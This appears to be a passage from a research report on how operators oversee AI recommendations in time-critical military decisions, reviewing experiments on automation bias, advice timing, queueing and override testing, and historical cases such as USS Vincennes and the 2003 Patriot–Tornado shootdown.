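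The public's practice score complicates the comparison. Guessing between the two possible answers would be right 50% of the time, so many of these people could barely do the task. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart may be sensible to follow an extensively tested adviser. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably does not explain all of it. They suggest that military training helped, but they could not separate its effect from other differences, such as the cadets taking the survey three years later, when AI tools were more familiar.

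Cadets also changed their answers more often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it described the adviser as still in testing (4.6%). The public's rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. This is some reason to show trained operators a system's test record. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to accuracy, because the researchers randomised whether the advice was right or wrong.

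The results on algorithm aversion are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and members of the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 702 people had five easy rounds each, 45% of them with algorithmic advice, which makes about 1,580 trials with such advice in all. The paper counts 1,592, so its total seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the first answer. If so, a participant whose first answer was correct and matched the advice would count as averse for keeping it.

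A survey of cadets is weak evidence of how a crew behaves in combat. The cadets received a small course bonus for finishing the survey, and a wrong answer had no consequences. They worked alone on one aircraft at a time, and none of them received a telephone message with information the algorithm lacked. Every scored round had a time limit, so the results don't isolate the effect of time pressure. The design also could not detect errors of omission, which matter under veto control because a wrong launch goes ahead if the operator fails to act.

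The cadets were also new to the system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A crew that has received correct recommendations for months might check them less carefully than a cadet who has seen only ten.

### Advice before or after the operator's own answer

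The cadets gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas the officer on the warship sees the recommendation first. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) compared these two arrangements in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, which reports experiments with paid online participants in the United States.

In each logic puzzle, participants chose one medicine for a sick alien, using its list of symptoms and its own set of treatment rules. The AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an adequate but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, with a short explanation. Some participants saw this advice with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving a first answer, some had no advice, and some had a random mixture.

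In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, about half of them with timers on the screen. One timer showed a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle and changed colour as the time ran out, but participants could continue past it. Those who saw the AI's advice after answering had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider. The table shows the average time per puzzle, the accuracy score (with half a point for an adequate medicine) and how often people gave the same answer as the AI when a better one existed.

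| Arrangement | Time without and with timers | Accuracy without and with timers | Agreed with poor advice, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 86 s, 44 s | 66%, 51% | – |
| Advice first | 76 s, 41 s | 77%, 74% | 41%, 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 s, 55 s | 79%, 76% | 36%, 44% |

Without timers, seeing the advice first made no significant difference. With timers, people who saw it first were 14 seconds faster on each puzzle but agreed with poor advice much more often. Their accuracy was still about the same because most of the advice was good. Advice also reduced the loss of accuracy under the timers, from 15 percentage points to about three.

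People who make more decisions can make more mistakes even when their accuracy is similar. At these average speeds, someone who sees the advice first would do about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, gaining 21.7 points and losing 7.6. Someone who answers first would do about 22, gaining 16.6 points and losing 5.2. If each lost point were a strike on the wrong building, a commander judging the faster arrangement would need to consider the number of errors as well as the accuracy rate.

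The likely explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust too little. Swaroop and colleagues describe how people under time pressure stop adjusting sooner. In an earlier experiment they review, Rastogi and colleagues found that more time helped people move away from an AI recommendation towards their own knowledge. In another, by Cao and colleagues, people gave their own answer first, and those with less time to reconsider usually relied less on the AI's advice. Time pressure therefore seems to make people stay closer to whichever answer came first. Asking the officer for her own answer first protects her from a bad recommendation, but may also make her slower to accept a good one.

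Some participants followed the system much more readily than others. Swaroop and colleagues split them into two equal groups by how often they agreed with poor advice. People who agreed with poor advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. The group that relied less on the AI was more accurate than either unaided people or the AI alone, while the group that relied more was not clearly better than both. Standard personality questions did not reliably predict who belonged to which group, so a navy would have to observe its officers using the system to find out.

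The best time to show the advice also differed between the groups. On hard puzzles with timers, people who over-relied were right 55% of the time when the advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. The others were about equally accurate either way, but faster when the advice came first. This comparison was exploratory and used only participants who had a mixture of arrangements, so the design it suggests needs testing before adoption. It also covers a single session, and an officer's habits might change over a deployment.

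In a first experiment with 159 people, the timers were turned on or off every five minutes, and participants who had worked under them kept much of their speed once they were off. This matters for training and for slower decisions, because a crew might likewise carry the habits of a missile engagement into a decision that allows several minutes.

In the main experiment, people without timers followed poor advice more often when they saw advice first on only some puzzles than when they saw it first on all of them. Hiding recommendations at random to keep reviewers alert could therefore make them trust the remaining ones too much. Swaroop and colleagues did not find this effect among people with timers.

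Everything needed for the right answer in these puzzles was on the screen, so participants could catch the AI's mistakes by reasoning carefully. They did not have to remember a fact that wasn't displayed, like the medical flight. Having to answer first may help an officer remember such a fact, because she has to think about the aircraft before she sees the word "hostile", but the puzzles did not test this.

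### Recommendations for emergency clinicians

Trained clinicians face decisions in which information arrives while a patient gets worse. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues tested decision support in an online experiment with simulated cases. The participants were 35 senior clinicians from six US health systems, including surgeons and emergency and critical care doctors.

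Each participant handled 12 cases of injured children, based on real hospital records. A recorded voice reported the accident, the vital signs and the examination findings over 73 to 108 seconds. The participant had until 30 seconds after the report ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other urgent treatment. In some cases the participant had no support, and in some a display collected the findings and highlighted abnormal ones. In others, the display also gave a recommendation at the end, which was right three times out of four.

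The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). The summary alone brought no significant improvement, but it also wasn't significantly worse than the summary with a recommendation. Neither display measurably slowed the clinicians. A summary with recommendations can therefore help experts under time pressure even when a quarter of the recommendations are wrong, although the experiment doesn't prove that the recommendations themselves made the difference.

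The clinicians gave about half of their first answers before hearing the examination findings. In a third of the decisions with a recommendation, they had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. When a correct recommendation contradicted an answer they had already given, they corrected 15 mistakes and kept 51. When a wrong recommendation contradicted a correct answer they had already given, they abandoned 2 correct answers and kept 29.

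This pattern fits the idea that people anchor on their own first answer when advice comes after it. Showing the recommendation earlier might prevent more mistakes, but the recommendation would then be based on less information. The same trade-off applies on the warship, where software that waits for another radar reading may be more accurate, but the officer may have decided by then.

Part of the benefit may have come from something other than the advice. Of the final answers clinicians chose during the recorded report, before any recommendation appeared, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations, compared with 55% with the summary alone and 56% without support. Some of this gap arises because clinicians who later corrected a mistake were not counted in the earlier period, but there were only about 16 such corrections. The cases with recommendations may also have been easier for other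 reasons.

Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency doctor found even a wrong recommendation useful because it made them stop and think, while a surgeon found disagreement with the system unsettling. Several worried that ignoring the advice could have legal consequences or cause distrust within the team, and a junior surgeon expected to find it harder to go against the system in a real emergency. An anonymous online experiment removes most of that pressure, so a junior officer whose captain can see the recommendation may be less willing to overrule it than these results suggest.

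### When the system leaves something out

The experiment closest to the officer's problem with the medical flight took place in a flight simulator. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (*Beyond Recommendations*, 2024) asked 32 professional airline pilots to choose an alternative airport after something went wrong. In one of the three scenarios, the system's recommendation ignored a fact an experienced pilot could work out.

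In that scenario, a power failure closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the flight was due to land. The system recommended Hanover, which is close and has good transport links for the passengers. But other aircraft bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, and the system did not take traffic into account. In the real event the scenario was based on, Hanover had filled up. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how many pilots would choose Hanover without thinking about the traffic.

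Each pilot used one of four versions of the system. The first showed a plain table of airports, with their weather, runways and distances. The second recommended up to three airports once the emergency began. The third, called continuous support, highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but never recommended one. The fourth also highlighted possible problems during normal flight, and added recommendations in an emergency.

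| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant. Eight pilots in each group is too few to establish that continuous support reduces the harm. If the second and fourth versions were equally good, a gap at least as large as six against three, in the same direction, would still arise by chance about 16% of the time. The evidence that a recommendation can stop experts from using what they know is stronger than the evidence for any particular remedy.

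Zhang and colleagues had told every pilot that the AI considered nothing outside the table. Six of the eight pilots who were given only recommendations still overlooked the traffic. The other two had set the recommendations aside and generated their own options. This suggests that a list of the combat system's data feeds, or a warning in training, may not be enough. Such a list helps an officer check a doubt she already has, but it may not prompt one.

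Hints can also mislead. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, an airport with no such traffic problem. Pilots thought the runways were safe, but several found the red hard to ignore, and some looked for airports without it. Pilots with the plain table either dismissed the wet runways in a few words or did not mention them. On the warship, a red symbol beside a harmless change of course could influence the officer in the same way, even if the software never recommends firing.

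The Hamburg scenario had no time pressure, so it does not show whether pilots would miss the traffic more often when rushed. The most urgent scenario, a passenger's heart attack over the Atlantic, had no similar problem for pilots to miss. The system recommended Casablanca, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it, including seven of the eight who had only the plain table.

After an engine failure, pilots with recommendations alone decided 85 seconds sooner on average than those with the plain table, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Continuous support saved 99 seconds, and combining it with recommendations saved 119. In the medical emergency, pilots with the combination decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, but the evidence for that difference was also weak.

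Pilots who had hints during normal flight could prepare a plan before anything went wrong, and a recommendation that matched the plan quickly confirmed it. Pilots who saw the recommendation with no plan of their own had to start from the proposed airport and look for reasons against it. Zhang and colleagues call the first approach forward reasoning and the second backward reasoning.

This advantage is easily lost. After the engine failure, pilots had to deal with the engine for several minutes, and by the time they chose an airport, the aircraft had moved and their plan was partly out of date. In the Hamburg scenario, most had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, which did not help them choose where to wait for the closed airport to reopen. A warship's crew could have the same trouble if they prepared for a missile but encountered an airliner that was not responding.

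Pilots who could change the system's criteria sometimes did so when they disagreed with its recommendation, removing or relaxing a criterion to see whether the airport they preferred would move up the list. One pilot reconsidered when he could not get the system's ranking to match his preference. Another suggested adding a blank column for facts the system did not include. On the warship, this column could hold the medical flight.

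More than half of the pilots wanted to know exactly what a figure on the screen included, such as whether the fuel estimate counted the final reserve. Far fewer asked how the AI worked. An officer deciding whether her message is new evidence similarly needs to know what information the software has already used. A long explanation of the classification method would take time to read and might still not show whether the software had information about the medical flight.

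The setting was realistic, but each pilot worked alone. Airliners normally have two pilots, and a second might have mentioned the traffic. The recommendations came from a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. None of the pilots faced an opponent trying to exploit the system.

### Fitting the display to the decision window

Only the cadets' experiment involved military participants, and it did not vary the order of advice. All the evidence on displays comes from civilian tasks, so the timings used in those tasks can guide tests on a warship but should not be adopted there without testing.

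When the officer has only 12 seconds to respond to the missile, asking for her own answer before showing the recommendation is probably too slow. Participants who answered first took about a third longer than those who saw the advice first. If the same were true at the console, a decision that took 9 seconds with the recommendation first would take about 12, all the time she has. Continuous support looks more promising because most of the thinking happens before the threat appears. If the officer could see expected flights and friendly movements throughout her watch, she might already know what belonged in the area when the recommendation arrived. The experiments have not tested continuous support at such speeds.

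The slower aircraft leaves more time. If the officer started at 10 seconds and took as long as the puzzle solvers, she would decide at 51 seconds when shown the recommendation first and at 65 seconds when she gave her own answer first. Both are well before the second-shot deadline at 99 seconds, so the extra 14 seconds would do no harm.

They could also help. Suppose the officer knows of the medical flight when the system gives odds of 4 to 1 that the aircraft is hostile. Firing has an expected loss of about 217, and holding fire about 29. If she followed the mistaken recommendation to fire 59% of the time, the rate for hurried participants who saw advice first, the average loss would be about 140. At 44%, the rate for those who answered before seeing advice, it would be about 111.

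This benefit depends on when she starts. If the extra seconds always took her past the second-shot deadline, an ordinary encounter would have an expected loss of 80 instead of 67.2. Asking for her answer first would then be worthwhile only if, in more than about a third of encounters, she had a fact as decisive as the medical flight. A display could ask for her answer first when there is plenty of time and show the recommendation immediately otherwise, but the crew would have to practise with both.

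The extra time is easier to find when reviewing target lists. Fourteen seconds is less than 2% of a 14-minute review. For 5,000 targets in a day, it adds up to about 19 hours of work, or 23 minutes for each of 50 reviewers. If a headquarters cannot spare that, its reviewers probably don't have enough time to look for missing information either.

A reviewer or an officer may also need help seeing what information is missing. Mastrianni and colleagues noticed that their display summarised the findings so far but did not point out which ones were missing. They suggest, but have not tested, a system that could show how likely a missing item is to change the recommendation, how long it would take to get, and how the patient's condition might change in the meantime. On the warship, such a display might give the officer the main facts she needs to decide whether to wait: nobody has called the aircraft,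 an answer would reverse the recommendation, and there is time for two calls before the second-shot deadline.

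## Staffing and testing the arrangement

So far the officer has had one aircraft to judge and nothing else to do. On a busy watch, other recommendations arrive while she is deciding, and they have to wait until she has finished.

### How one hold delays other decisions

Suppose recommendations reach the officer at random moments, one every 30 seconds on average, and she needs an average of 20 seconds to judge each. She is busy only two-thirds of the time, but several recommendations sometimes arrive close together, so the average one waits 40 seconds before she starts on it. The formula comes from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines:

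average wait = busy share × average judging time ÷ (1 − busy share)

Suppose she now postpones a quarter of the recommendations to check something, and each takes another 20 seconds of her attention. The average judging time rises by only 5 seconds, to 25, but the average wait rises to 125 seconds. She is busy five-sixths of the time, which halves the spare time she has to clear a backlog. Because she postpones one recommendation in four, each 20-second postponement adds, on average, 340 seconds to the total waiting time across all recommendations.

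That average wait is longer than the aircraft's 118-second decision window. The officer loses the second shot after 89 seconds. If she takes recommendations in order of arrival, the share still unanswered by then rises from 23% to 55%. How often she misses a deadline therefore depends partly on how often she holds other recommendations.

The formula assumes that judging times vary widely, with many short ones and a few long ones. If every judgement took exactly 20 seconds and every hold added exactly 20 more, the average waits would be 20 and 70 seconds. The formula also assumes a steady flow of recommendations. If a raid brings one every 20 seconds and each takes 25 seconds to judge, the backlog grows by about one recommendation every 100 seconds until the raid ends.

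Small additions to the judging time can make the average wait much longer. The puzzle solvers who gave their own answer before seeing advice took about a third longer. If the officer also answered first on every recommendation and slowed by as much, the average wait would rise from 40 seconds to 213, even without any holds.

A hold delays other decisions only while it occupies her. She can judge other tracks while a colleague makes the radio call. The table compares this with other remedies, starting from the 125-second wait.

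| Change | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 125 s |
| A colleague does the checking, and each hold takes 5 s of the officer's attention | 52 s |
| A filter removes one recommendation in five | 50 s |
| The display groups recommendations in pairs, and each pair takes 35 s instead of 50 | 49 s |
| The system makes half as many recommendations | 18 s |
| A second officer works from the same list | 5 s |

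Nobody reviews the recommendations a filter removes, so the officer cannot correct the filter's mistakes. Grouping recommendations suits two aircraft in formation, but one wrong answer then applies to both. To halve the number of recommendations, a ship might have to use stricter criteria or defend a smaller area, whereas the commander of a targeting staff can ask for fewer targets a day.

The second officer helps most if both officers take the next item from a shared list. With separate lists, one officer may be idle while the other has a backlog, which raises the average wait to 18 seconds. If both officers have to approve every recommendation, the second officer does not shorten the queue.

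### One operator and four drones

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) tested how much one person can supervise. The 12 participants, mostly air force officers or reserve officer trainees, each controlled four simulated drones that had to strike 19 targets in 30 minutes. Everyone did a quieter session with 7 changes of plan and a busier one with 13. Three participants used each level of support, numbered here on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

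| Level | What the software did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed the schedule in a table | Middling scores, with little attention to spare |
| 2 | Showed the schedule as a timeline | Moderate results throughout |
| 4 | Also marked busy periods ahead and suggested which targets to delay | Lowest scores in the busier session |
| 6 | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it, with up to 30 seconds' notice | Highest scores and least waiting |

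In the busier session, the veto group scored significantly higher than the level 4 group, but not than the other two groups. In the quieter session, no difference between the levels was significant.

When headquarters withdrew a target, the operator had to make sure that no drone attacked it. Participants failed to do this eight times, seven of them in the busier session. The level 1 group made the most of these errors, although the report's summary attributes more of them to the veto level. The differences between levels were not significant. Each participant had about five chances to make this error, or 15 for each level. A group that made no errors in 15 chances could still have a true error rate of up to 18%, so the experiment was too small to rank the levels on safety.

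Participants could also ask to postpone a target's deadline. They made between 1 and 41 requests a session, and the level 4 group made the most. Some participants neglected other drones while pursuing one delay, and kept asking until the last moment, when approval was unlikely. A successful request often upset the timing of later targets. Mitchell and colleagues blamed the level 4 group's poor scores on this use of delays. In their view, the software had drawn attention to distant problems, which participants then tried to solve all at once. A cap on total holding time would limit this behaviour, but the software must also avoid suggesting more delays than an operator can manage.

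The researchers divided the time that drones spent waiting for the operator into three parts: time when the operator was dealing with that drone, time when the operator was busy with another (queueing), and time when the operator had not noticed that the drone needed attention. The last part was the largest, at 63% of waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Queueing accounted for only 5% and 11%.

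This limits what the queue formula can predict, because the formula assumes that the officer turns to the next recommendation as soon as she is free. A ship could have enough people on watch and still miss deadlines because nobody saw the recommendation. Waiting caused by lost awareness also had the strongest correlation with scores, at −0.89, with longer waits accompanying lower scores. But part of that correlation results from how the two were measured, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting time.

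Mitchell and colleagues cite older research suggesting that operators should be busy no more than 70% of the time. If a recommendation arrives every 30 seconds, the officer can spend an average of 21 seconds on each. The officer could give an extra 20 seconds to one recommendation in 20, but not to one in four.

Some overloaded participants gave up on one drone and kept control of the rest, while others tried to manage all four and missed most of their deadlines. A commander could decide beforehand which tracks an overloaded officer should hand over or drop. Most participants had less than two hours' training, and the simulated drones flew faster than real ones, so the numbers don't show how many drones an experienced crew could supervise.

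### What an assessor should measure

Suppose two crews each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations stopped | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Right recommendations stopped | 12 of 980 | 28 of 980 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |

The crews have the same override rate, but crew A lets 2 errors through and crew B lets 18 through. A low override rate therefore proves nothing on its own. These five measures give a better picture:

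| Measure | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Share of wrong recommendations stopped in time | An override that comes too late to work counts as a miss |
| Share of right recommendations wrongly stopped | A crew can stop every error by rejecting everything |
| Time to override | The slowest answers matter more than the average |
| Share of holds that changed the decision | A figure near zero suggests that the crew holds out of habit |
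| Share of holds that outlasted the window | In these cases the default action settled the outcome |

A test that counts only presses of the veto button can miss overrides. In the drone experiment, the veto group correctly cancelled 13 attacks but used the button for only five. They cancelled the other eight by removing the target from the drone's plan.

Override time should be measured from the moment the operator has both the recommendation and the decisive fact until her command takes effect. Otherwise, an operator who reacts within five seconds to a late telephone message will look slow.

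Even when postponing is the right choice, it usually doesn't change the decision. The radio call leads the officer to hold fire in only 18 of 100 encounters, but it cuts the expected loss by more than half.

An assessor also has to judge each decision by the evidence available at the time. After the message about the medical flight, the odds that the aircraft was hostile were 0.4 to 1, a probability of about 29%. An officer who held fire would have made the right decision even if the aircraft turned out to be hostile and the outcome was bad.

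These measures can fill gaps in a contract. Boardman and McNeish reproduce sample requirements that a NATO research group drafted, such as giving a trained person "sufficient time" to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project still has to supply the figure and a test, probably with users in a live or simulated setting. For the warship, the requirement might be that an officer who receives a recommendation every 30 seconds stops at least 95% of wrong launches before the second-shot deadline. If the requirement left out the workload, a supplier could pass the test by showing the officer one aircraft at a time.

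### How many errors a test needs

A crew that catches every error in a test may have been lucky. If its true miss rate is *p*, its chance of catching all *n* errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5% and 60 errors, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. An assessor who sees no misses in 60 errors can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is below about 5%. When there are no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

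| Limit the assessor wants to show | Errors needed with no misses | Cases needed if 2% of recommendations are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 1,500 |
| 5% | 60 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 15,000 |

If the test allows one miss, the assessor needs about 93 errors instead of 60 to show a miss rate below 5%, and has to choose that plan before the test starts. Adding cases after a failure until the result looks good would make the stated confidence too high.

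The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent and equally hard to catch. Testing one officer on 60 easy errors gives little evidence of how well she would catch hard ones or how well her colleagues would perform. If the 60 errors are divided equally among four kinds, catching them all shows only that the miss rate for each kind is below 18%.

### Planting errors

At one recommendation every 30 seconds, 3,000 cases take 25 hours of continuous work. An assessor can save time by planting errors, or deliberately wrong recommendations, in the exercise. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the crew encounters 60 errors in 600 cases, which take five hours.

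The disadvantage is that a crew that knows every exercise contains planted errors will check more carefully than it does at sea, where months may pass without an obvious mistake. Exercise results will therefore overstate how well the crew catches errors at sea. This fits Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems.

Assessors can reduce the problem by varying the number of errors, including sessions with none, and by testing during ordinary simulator watches. They can also run a smaller comparison at the natural error rate. At 2%, a test needs 500 cases to include ten errors, which takes a little over four hours. If a crew catches nearly every error when one recommendation in ten is wrong, but only six of the ten errors at the natural rate, the faster test is not a safe guide to its performance at sea.

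Planted errors should resemble those the system might really make. The questions that Larwood and colleagues use to analyse systems suggest several kinds, such as repeated mistakes about one type of aircraft, a recommendation that flips after a tiny change in the data, and false confidence near the limits of the system's design. Their method is untested, but it gives assessors more options than swapping "hostile" and "friendly".

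Some test cases should depend on a fact that only the operator has. She might learn about the medical flight by telephone ten minutes before the aircraft appears, among several routine messages, so that she has to remember it without a prompt. If she gets the message just as the recommendation arrives, the test measures whether she can apply the fact but not whether she would recall it. Other cases should include a message that ought to change nothing, such as a flight plan that the software has already used, to test whether she counts the same evidence twice.

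The test should also cover fatigue, which laboratory researchers usually try to exclude. Douer and Meyer, for instance, limited each block of their experiment to 50 decisions so that participants would not tire. A navy needs to know how its officers perform in the last hour of a night watch, so it should plant errors then as well as in the first hour. If the officers caught all 30 errors planted in each half of the watch, the navy could show that their miss rate was below about 10% in each half.

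### Responsibility in theory, in practice and in people's own eyes

A test can also show how much a person's decisions depend on the system. Douer and Meyer compared the share of responsibility their ResQu model predicts for a rational operator with the share people actually took and the share they felt they had.

In the first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors. They used the length of a rectangle to judge whether a product was defective, while a red or green light showed the system's classification. The task was harder for half of the students because the lengths of good and defective products overlapped more. Each student worked with two systems, one that was right 69% of the time and one that was right 87% of the time.

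| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The model did well except when less accurate students used the accurate system. These students should have followed the light almost every time, but they trusted their own judgement too much. Their large share of responsibility reflected this mistake, and student and system together told good products from defective ones less well than the system did alone.

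A second experiment, with 30 students who were less accurate, produced almost the same gap between the predicted share (12%) and the measured share (43%). It also included a system that was just as good at telling defective products from sound ones but raised many more false alarms, because its designers had set it to miss almost no defects. The students rightly relied on this system less, and their measured share rose to 85%, compared with a predicted 73%.

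Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured averages, so the model put the six conditions in nearly the right order and spacing. But two of its predictions were more than 30 percentage points too low.

The students rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. The less accurate students rated theirs 4.3 with the less accurate system and 2.5 with the accurate one. The ratings rose and fell with the measured shares, but they depended more on the students' opinion of the system than on their actual contribution. Because these ratings cannot be converted into percentages, the study does not show whether the students felt too responsible or not responsible enough.

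The ratings suggest that a naval officer with an excellent system may feel little responsibility for launches she formally approves. The experiments did not test whether people who feel less responsible also check less. An assessor could calculate the measured share from a log of recommendations and decisions, but should not treat a high share as a success.

### Records for later review

All of these measures require records, which must cover accepted and unanswered recommendations as well as overrides and holds. Otherwise, an assessor can count the errors a crew stopped but not the ones it let through.

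| Record | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The display as the operator saw it, with the software version and the data feeds in use | To judge what she could have known |
| The times of the recommendation, each hold, the answer and its effect | To find late overrides and holds that outlasted the window |
| The deadlines and default action in force | To tell a decision from a timeout |
| Voice and telephone messages | To recover facts that never entered the software |
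| The reason for a hold or override | To separate new information from habit or distrust |
| Other recommendations waiting at the time | To see whether workload caused the delay |
| What the target proved to be, and how anyone knows | To work out which recommendations were wrong |

In the drone experiment, Mitchell and colleagues logged every mouse click and message, recorded the drones' positions every ten seconds and saved screenshots about every two minutes. These records and an observer's notes let them reconstruct each session. The warship would need more frequent screenshots, because the entire time available to decide about the aircraft could fall between two of them. A ship at sea may also have no observer to explain an odd decision, which makes the voice recordings more important.

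Recording must not add to the officer's work during an engagement. If typing a reason took 5 seconds after each hold, the average wait in the queue would rise from 125 seconds to 184. If she had to spend 5 extra seconds on every recommendation, she would have no spare time and the backlog would keep growing. Pressing one key to give a broad reason, such as "new message" or "sensor fault", is enough at the time. She can give a fuller account afterwards, and the record should show when she gave it, because knowing the outcome may change how she remembers the decision.

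The hardest item to record is what the target really was. An aircraft that the officer lets pass may fly away unidentified, and the wreckage of one that is shot down may be impossible to recover. The cases where the target's identity is known are then an unrepresentative sample, so operational records cannot replace tests with planted errors, where the assessor knows the right answer.

Operational records can still show a change in behaviour. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the decisions they accept. If an officer starts approving recommendations faster than anyone could read them, the change is worth investigating, though the cause may be a long queue rather than carelessness. Crews who expect punishment for overrides that turn out badly may stop overriding or give safe reasons instead of their real ones. Boardman and McNeish therefore call for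 a culture in which people can report mistakes and loss of control, and for a record of who is responsible for a system's effects.

They also recommend regular debriefs throughout a system's life, especially when it is new, after engineers retrain its model and when it moves to a different environment. These changes can alter both the errors a crew meets and the time it needs to judge a recommendation. A crew that stopped all 60 planted errors before an update has not shown that it can do so with the new version.

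## Overrides and delays in real operations

Official inquiries have reconstructed a few real decisions almost second by second. Readers can assess each case by asking what the system showed, what the people knew, how long they had, whether they could have waited, and what would have happened if they had done nothing. Investigators had recordings or witnesses for the older cases, but the accounts from 2026 come mostly from anonymous officials speaking to journalists, so they support weaker conclusions.

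### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers, displays and missiles. The official account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

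When the airliner took off, the Vincennes was already fighting Iranian small boats at close range. The Aegis tapes show that the system correctly recorded the aircraft climbing steadily, but the crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

The F-14 label came from a transponder code that an operator picked up early in the flight and that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had aimed the receiver at the area around Bandar Abbas, which is also a military airfield. The receiver did not follow the aircraft automatically, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the label.

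| Time before the decision to fire | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 min 5 s | The ship first detected the airliner |
| About 4 min | The captain learned of a possible threat |
| About 3 min | His air warfare officer asked to fire at 20 miles, and he held off |
| 20 to 30 s | A petty officer first reported that the aircraft was descending |

The captain postponed the decision whether to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it to support the F-14 identification. While he waited, the aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings, and his crew wrongly told him that it was descending.

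General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide. The captain also wanted to fire early enough to leave time for a further attempt, much like the officer with her second-shot deadline. But checking the height would have taken only a glance at a readout directly in front of the air warfare officer, who passed on the petty officer's report without looking. The captain's large screens could not show height in real time.

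Two Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led the petty officer to reject data that did not fit the attack he expected. Three other crew members supported his report, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. If they were repeating what they had heard, their support added no evidence to his report.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the height report alone was unlikely to have settled the matter, while Crist thought it might have been pivotal. It would be pivotal in the hypothetical warship example. If the odds start at 4 to 1 and the height report changes them by a factor of four, a climb lowers them to 1 to 1 and the officer holds fire, while a dive raises them to 16 to 1 and she fires.

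The ship fired its missiles on the captain's order and apparently would have held fire without it. But holding fire looked dangerous because, the previous year, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark, whose crew had not fired back. Revised rules then stressed that commanders did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Crowe concluded that the captain had acted reasonably given what he had been told.

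The crew of another ship, the USS Sides, correctly judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* also noted that at least one nearby US ship had the same information and interpreted it properly. But the aircraft was flying towards the Vincennes, so the crew of the Sides were probably under less pressure.

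The official inquiry does not support Kahn and colleagues' description of the case as algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. Crowe wrote that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The crew acted against correct height data, but they did not overrule a recommendation to hold fire. Crowe proposed putting the most important data on the large screens, including whether a contact was ascending or descending.

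### Patriot and the Tornado, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. A Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in early April. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British inquiry, which covered only the Tornado.

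The Patriot display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the battery. Engineers had programmed the classification rules to cover many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's flight path matched those rules as the aircraft began descending towards its base. The inquiry board thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

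The crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board found that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. This is unusually direct official evidence that a short wait would probably have prevented a disaster. Waiting is not always safe, however, because a real missile could hit the battery during the delay.

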